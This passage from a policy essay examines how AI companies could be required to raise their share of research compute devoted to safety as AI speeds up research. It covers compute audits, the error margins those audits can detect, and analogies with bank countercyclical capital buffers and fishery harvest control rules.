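Dean and Larsen describe the records this would take. For every job, the company logs the number of chip-hours used, the type of chip, when the job ran, and for whom. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started. An auditor could then trace a chain of automated experiments back to the project that began it, which matters more as agents launch more of the work.

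The company then has to convert different chips to a common unit. Suppose the 4,000 safety chips in the earlier example are an old type, and each does a third as much work as one of the other 46,000 research chips. The safety share of research compute is 8 percent if the company counts chips, but 2.8 percent if it counts the work they can do. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders can see which figure they are getting.

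Dean and Larsen would then classify jobs, using a mixture of AI and human judgment to decide which ones advance capabilities. Serving customers can partly count as capability work. In their example, customers use 19 percent of all compute, but 2 of those 19 percentage points produce material that the company later uses in training. Counting those 2 points raises the share for capability work from 64 to 66 percent.

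No definition will settle every case of research that helps both safety and capabilities. Under a broad definition of safety research, a company could meet its required share with work it would have done anyway. Under a narrow one, useful safety work would count against the company if it also helped capabilities, so the company might do less of it. Dean and Larsen accept that their own boundary is fuzzy, but argue that its exact position matters little so long as the company can't get large capability gains from compute that isn't counted as capability research. That standard works well for a limit on capability research. A required safety share also needs a test of whether the work helps safety, because a project with no effect on capabilities may have no effect on safety either.

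To let outsiders judge the boundary, each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged elsewhere, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misplaced project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent. A sample with no misplaced projects therefore suggests that less than about a tenth of the category's compute is misclassified, provided the descriptions are good enough for a reader to recognise a misplaced project. At a safety share of 30 percent, a tenth of that share is 3 percentage points of research compute, as much as the ramp adds when the speedup rises by 0.2.

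A third-party auditor would check the whole disclosure, which would also include unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error. Dean and Larsen want companies to make these disclosures where false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They still worry about dishonest executives and about staff who mislead their leaders. But they think such a requirement would probably prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards may want to be sure the disclosures are true.

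A simpler rule would still require most of this work. A 14-day wait before using a new model in research is easy to state, but Lifland points out that an auditor would have to check that no internal job used the model early, which again means accounting for all the compute. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a cap on capability compute as about as good as such a wait or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

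### Which changes an audit could detect

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown if a company is determined to mislead the auditor. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. In their summary of the estimate, they don't say what the 6 percent is a percentage of, and the usefulness of the audit depends on that.

Since their disclosures express each use as a share of all compute, the error may well be 6 percentage points of all compute. For a company with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips. If half of the chips do research, the error is 12 percentage points of research compute, the base in the running example.

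| Change in the required safety share | Points of research compute | Points of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, speedup rises by 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Staircase, one jump | 6 | 3 |
| Ramp, speedup rises from 1.2 to 2.0 | 12 | 6 |
| Step rule, threshold crossed | 24 | 12 |

An auditor with this error could show that a company had ignored the step rule, because the shortfall would be twice the error, but could not detect a company that skipped one jump of the staircase. If a company kept its safety share at 6 percent under the ramp, the shortfall would not equal the error until the speedup had risen from 1.2 to 2.0. The auditor could therefore first prove a breach of the ramp at about the speedup where the step rule would have triggered, so much of the ramp's early, gradual response would depend on trust.

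Proving that a share has changed is harder than proving that it is too low, because it takes two measurements and both contain errors. Suppose a company reports that its safety share has risen from 6 to 30 percent of research compute, or from 3 to 15 percent of all compute. The true share could have been 9 percent of all compute both times. If the auditor makes the same mistake in both periods, the errors cancel and the comparison is much more accurate, but the auditor can't count on that when the company has a reason to change what it hides.

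The 6 percent could instead be relative to the figure the company reports. A reported safety share of 30 percent would then be off by at most 1.8 points, and one of 18 percent by about 1.1. An auditor could confirm an increase between two disclosures if the second share was at least 13 percent larger than the first. Starting from 18 percent, the share would have to reach 20.3 percent, which the ramp requires when the speedup rises by about 0.15. An auditor this precise could enforce a shallow slope reasonably well but would still miss some monthly changes.

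More frequent audits help only with random errors. If a company published 26 disclosures a year and their errors were independent, averaging them would cut an error of 6 points to about 1.2. But if a project was put in the wrong category in all 26, averaging would not reduce that error. A regulator could also add a safety margin by requiring a reported share high enough that the company would comply even if the audit was wrong by its full error. On the wider reading, this would add 12 points to every required share of research compute, even for honest companies.

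These calculations assume the required share is known. Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits, which are fixed, from conditional ones, which depend on something such as a risk assessment. An auditor can check a constant floor by verifying where the compute went, but a ramp or a step also requires verifying the speedup, which is currently less certain. METR's 95 percent interval for Anthropic's pace, 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to required shares from 10.5 to 30 percent on the ramp, and to either 6 or 30 percent under the step rule. An auditor with complete compute records therefore couldn't tell whether a company with an 18 percent safety share had met the requirement under either rule.

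## What bank capital and fishing rules show

Bank and fishery regulators have tied requirements to uncertain signals for years, usually through rules that adjust the requirement gradually as the signal changes. Their experience shows what happens when a signal is late, wrong or disputed. Much of the evidence comes from simulations and tests on past data, because few of these rules have been in force during a crisis.

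### A buffer that rises with credit

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake. It absorbs losses before depositors or lenders suffer any. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, added a countercyclical capital buffer to the normal minimum. National authorities make banks build up this extra capital when credit grows too fast. When trouble comes, the authorities relax the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

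The signal is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is total credit to households and non-financial businesses as a percentage of GDP, minus that percentage's long-term trend. If credit is 140 percent of GDP and the trend is 130 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets the size of the buffer according to the gap. The buffer is zero when the gap is 2 points or less. Above that, it rises in a straight line, by about 0.31 percent of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier ones counting for more) for each point, until it reaches 2.5 percent at a gap of 10 points. The committee wanted a lower threshold that the gap would pass at least two to three years before a crisis, but not in normal times. It also wanted the buffer to reach its maximum before any major crisis.

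Authorities announce increases in the capital buffer up to 12 months ahead, which gives banks time to raise the capital. Reductions take effect immediately, because a bank that had to preserve its buffer in a crisis might cut its lending. An AI emergency calls for more safety work, so a safety share would need the opposite arrangement, in which the company can raise the share at once but lower it only after notice.

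The committee's data for the United Kingdom show how the ramp would have worked before the crisis that began there in the third quarter of 2007. The last column assumes that the authority gave a full year's notice of every increase and ignored a brief dip in the gap at the end of 2006.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP gap | Buffer under the guide | Buffer in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, third | 2.8 | 0.25% | 0% |
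| 2005, third | 4.4 | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 6.2 | 1.31% | 0.31% |
| 2006, third | 10.0 | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| 2007, first | 10.3 | 2.5% | 1.31% |
| 2007, third | 14.0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed £0.75 billion of extra capital a year before the crisis and £2.5 billion by the quarter in which it began. The guide's first warning came three years before the crisis, but the bank would have had to add most of the buffer in the last year because the gap grew faster as the crisis approached.

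A step rule with its threshold at a gap of 6 would have done better here, triggering in early 2006 and putting the full buffer in force by early 2007, half a year before the ramp. With its threshold at 10, the step rule would have reached the full buffer in the same quarter as the ramp, but banks would have held no extra capital until then. The ramp was less sensitive to where the committee set the thresholds, which matters when nobody knows the right values in advance.

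The gap would have been a poor signal for when to release the buffer. It kept rising after the crisis began and reached 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling. A regulator following the formula would have required the full buffer just when banks most needed to use it. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that the gap works best as a signal for building up capital. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, are better for timing the release because they react as banks get into trouble. A safety rule may likewise need one signal for raising the share and another for lowering it.

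### How well the gap predicted crises

The Basel Committee's guidance gives the gap before 24 banking crises and classifies nine of them as very severe. In the third year before the crisis, the average gap was above 2 points in 18 of the 24 cases, including all nine very severe ones. In the final year, it was above 10 in 15 cases, between 2 and 10 in four, and below 2 in five. These figures probably overstate how well the guide works, because the committee chose its lower and upper thresholds, 2 and 10, by looking at the same crises.

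In one of the failures, Japan's 1992 crisis, the average gap fell from 11.8 points three years before the crisis to 2.5 points in the year before it. A buffer that followed the ramp down would have shrunk from 2.5 percent to about 0.1 percent before the crisis. A minimum holding period of several years would have kept the capital in place.

In Germany the gap averaged −11 points in the year before the 2007 crisis, because the danger came from banks' exposures abroad. The framework partly corrects for this by basing each bank's buffer on the countries where it lends. An AI company's own speedup does not reflect danger from a rival's system either, and a rule based on it would have no such correction.

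The gap also gave some warnings very early and others that were not followed by a full crisis. It signalled trouble in the Netherlands from 1998 to 2004, but the banking crisis came in 2008. It was high in Germany in the late 1990s, and German banks then came under severe strain but avoided a full crisis.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, compared six indicators of crises in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. They scored each on how well it traded missed crises against false alarms, whatever the relative weight given to the two errors. The credit-to-GDP gap was the best single indicator two to five years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that goes to interest and repayments, was the best. In emerging economies the gap was only slightly better than chance more than three years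 ahead, though those samples contained at most ten crises.

### Critics of the signal

The economists Repullo and Saurina objected that the gap tends to rise when the economy slows, so it could make banks raise capital in a recession. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis replied that the correlation between the gap and growth across 53 countries was only −0.08, and that it almost disappeared when they left out crises and periods in which the guide would have required no buffer. They also argued that the buffer is meant to protect banks from booms and busts in credit, which last longer than ordinary business cycles.

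Edge and Meisenzahl pointed out that new data can change the estimate of where the trend stood in earlier years, so a gap that looked alarming at the time may later look harmless. The BIS researchers answered that a regulator has to act without knowing the future. When they calculated the gap with hindsight, it predicted crises better only in the last year before a crisis, too late for banks to raise capital. A later revision therefore doesn't prove that the original warning was useless, and the same would hold for revised estimates of AI speedup.

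The starting date of the data also affects the gap. In simulations, dropping the first five years still changed the gap ten years later by about 4 points or more in roughly a quarter of cases. The buffer was usually the same, though, because a ramp passes on measurement errors only in its middle section, and many gaps lay below 2 or above 10, where the ramp is flat.

Other critics question whether the elaborate trend is worth calculating. Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, show that the gap is nearly equivalent to the 16-quarter change in the credit ratio. SEACEN's *Credit where credit is due* points out that the trend relies heavily on the distant past and warns against using the gap mechanically. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, Drehmann and a colleague have since acknowledged drawbacks in the measure but also found problems with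 the proposed fixes.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also oppose using the gap mechanically. They defend it as a common starting point that makes authorities explain their judgments. They also expect it to predict less well if the policy succeeds, because banks with enough capital would survive booms that used to end in crises. A safety rule could have the same problem. If the added safety research prevented disasters, critics could cite their absence as proof that the signal had been false.

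### How authorities use the guide

It is hard to count how often authorities depart from the guide, because the framework treats it as one input among several. The Basel Committee says the guide "does not always work well", and authorities may set a higher or lower buffer if they explain why. The ECB (2019), the euro area's central bank, calls the European approach "guided discretion". By 2014 the Bank of England was using 18 core indicators, and the central banks of Switzerland, Norway and India were each using a few besides the gap. South Africa's central bank had argued that the gap didn't suit its circumstances.

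Discretion lets an authority ignore a credit-to-GDP gap that has risen only because GDP fell. It also exposes the authority to lobbying by banks, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis expect stiff political resistance to any increase in capital requirements during a recession. An AI company's managers would face at least as much pressure, since they would be judging their own firm.

More recently, authorities have moved away from waiting for the signal. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that more jurisdictions now require some buffer even when risks are neither subdued nor elevated. Central Banking's *Basel Committee examines use of CCyBs across jurisdictions* reports that these authorities have found it helpful to have capital in place that they can release.

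They have, in effect, raised the floor of the ramp. With a floor of 1 percent, a figure invented for illustration, German banks would have had some extra capital at home in 2007 even though the gap was −11. The drawback is that banks hold the capital through many quiet years. An AI company could do the equivalent by starting well above a 6 percent safety share and using the signal only to decide on increases beyond that. A missed alarm would then do less harm, and the company would already have projects and reviewers to expand.

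### Fishing less as a stock shrinks

Fisheries managers use harvest control rules, which set the next catch from an estimate of the stock. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* describes a common American version, the 40–10 rule. Boats may fish at the full target rate while the stock is above 40 percent of its unfished size. Below that trigger, the rate falls in a straight line to zero at 10 percent.

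Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfished stock is 100,000 tonnes and the full fishing rate is 20 percent a year. The catch is 8,000 tonnes when the stock is 40,000 tonnes, 2,500 when it is 25,000, and nothing when it is 10,000, the hard limit. The catch falls faster than the stock because boats take a smaller share of fewer fish. The permitted rate is already almost zero just above the hard limit, so the limit isn't a notch. A small error in counting fish near the limit therefore makes little difference to the catch, and fishers have little to gain from disputing the count.

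*Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries* found that actual fishing was less likely to exceed its targets where the rule included a lower limit on stock size. In the two American regions studied, the law automatically ends targeted fishing when the estimated stock falls below that limit. In British Columbia, managers and the minister had more discretion, and adherence to the rules was weaker. The comparison can't separate the effect of the limits from other differences between the regions, but it suggests that automatic limits are harder to set aside.

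### Slopes and closures in simulation

Under an all-or-nothing rule, boats take everything above a chosen stock size and nothing below it. Fisheries theory generally expects this to give high yields and protect the stock, but with frequent closures. Taking only a fraction of the surplus should reduce the closures, though the difference may be small in practice. Kaitala's *Harvesting Strategies in a Fish Stock Dominated by Low-frequency Variability* compared three strategies for Norwegian herring, including one that takes a fraction of the surplus above a threshold. Yields and the risk of near-extinction were similar under all three. The fractional strategy had a slightly higher yield, but its catches varied slightly more.

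*Operational Harvest Control Rules and their Application to a Recovering Forage Fish* (Zahner, 2023) simulated ten harvest rules for the herring of Prince William Sound in Alaska. That stock collapsed in the early 1990s, and the fishery has been closed since 1999. Zahner ran each rule through 150 simulations of 30 years, with 15 years of good breeding followed by 15 of poor breeding. Each rule's score combined the average catch, its stability from year to year and the size of the stock. A rule that did unacceptably badly on any of the three scored zero overall.

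| Rule | No fishing below | Full rate from | Full rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low start | 10,000 t | 38,555 t | 20% | 0.336 |
| Current rule | 19,958 t | 38,555 t | 20% | 0.309 |
| Current rule with a jump at 60,000 t | 19,958 t | 38,555 t | 20%, then 60% | 0.212 |
| Current rule with double the rate | 19,958 t | 38,555 t | 40% | 0.206 |
| High start | 30,000 t | 38,555 t | 20% | 0 |

The high-start rule comes closest to all-or-nothing, because its slope is more than three times as steep as the low-start rule's. It scored zero because the average catch fell short of 3,000 tonnes a year. Across the ten rules, the fishery was closed in 0 to 60 percent of years. The low-start rule reduced the risk of closure, and its stock still ended only about 10 percent smaller than with no fishing.

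The results favour an early, gentle slope, but they don't isolate the effect of steepness, because the steepest rule also opened the fishery at the highest stock size. The rule with a jump scored low, but this is weak evidence against jumps because that rule also tripled the harvest rate. Zahner didn't test a pure all-or-nothing rule.

In these simulations, breeding conditions affected the stock far more than fishing did. Even without fishing, the median stock ended at 17,385 tonnes, below the level at which the current rule would reopen the fishery. A fishing rule can't do much about poor breeding conditions. Similarly, if most of the risk from AI came from rival companies, even a perfectly timed safety share at one company wouldn't reduce it much.

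*Comparing alternative harvest strategies to address robustness to recruitment variability and uncertainty* (Zahner, Goethel and colleagues) tested ten strategies for harvesting Alaskan sablefish under three patterns of breeding. None prevented a decline when breeding failed for 20 years. Some limited how much the catch could change from year to year. These limits brought little long-term benefit and raised the risk during a collapse, because catches couldn't fall quickly enough.

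A smooth schedule can still change the safety share quickly when the danger signal changes quickly. But if a company also capped the monthly change at, say, 2 percentage points, raising the share from 6 to 30 percent would take a year however quickly the danger grew. Capping only decreases would be much safer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank regulators can test a signal on decades of data from many countries. They need that much because, as Drehmann and Tsatsaronis note, crises come roughly once every 20 to 25 years, so most countries' records contain two or fewer. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis recommend using the gap only after at least ten years of credit data. Zahner's model of the herring stock drew on 42 years of data. By contrast, METR's baseline for Anthropic's speedup went back only to March 2024, and no AI company has been through a catastrophe from which anyone could learn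 the right threshold.

Regulators of banks and fisheries can also revise a rule after it fails. Financial crises do enormous damage, but economies recover and the next buffer can be larger. A fish stock can often rebuild during a closure, though the herring of Prince William Sound have not. A permanent loss of human control over AI would leave no chance to revise the rule. The threshold therefore can't be set by trial and error, and the case for acting on weak evidence is stronger than in banking or fisheries.

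The signals also move at different speeds. The British credit gap took two years to rise from 2.8 to 10 points, so a year's notice was barely workable. At the doubling time METR reported, the length of task that AI models can complete grows tenfold in a year, so if a company gave 12 months' notice of an increase in its safety share, the increase would be based on much weaker models than those available when it took effect.

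A capital requirement also differs from a safety share in what it controls. A bank's buffer is a stock of capital that accountants can measure, so a regulator can check that it is there before a crisis. A safety share controls only how much effort goes into building safety knowledge, and nobody can measure how much of that knowledge has accumulated. Two companies could both use 30 percent of their research compute for safety and end up with very different protection.

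AI companies could still test a rule in simulation before relying on it, as fisheries do. They could run a slope, a step and a staircase through thousands of simulated takeoffs, with noisy signals and delays, and discard any rule that fails in many of them. Zahner could fit the simulated herring to surveys of real ones, but a simulated takeoff would rest on judgments like those behind Gan's 75 percent. The simulations would therefore be more reliable for finding fragile rules than for identifying the best one.
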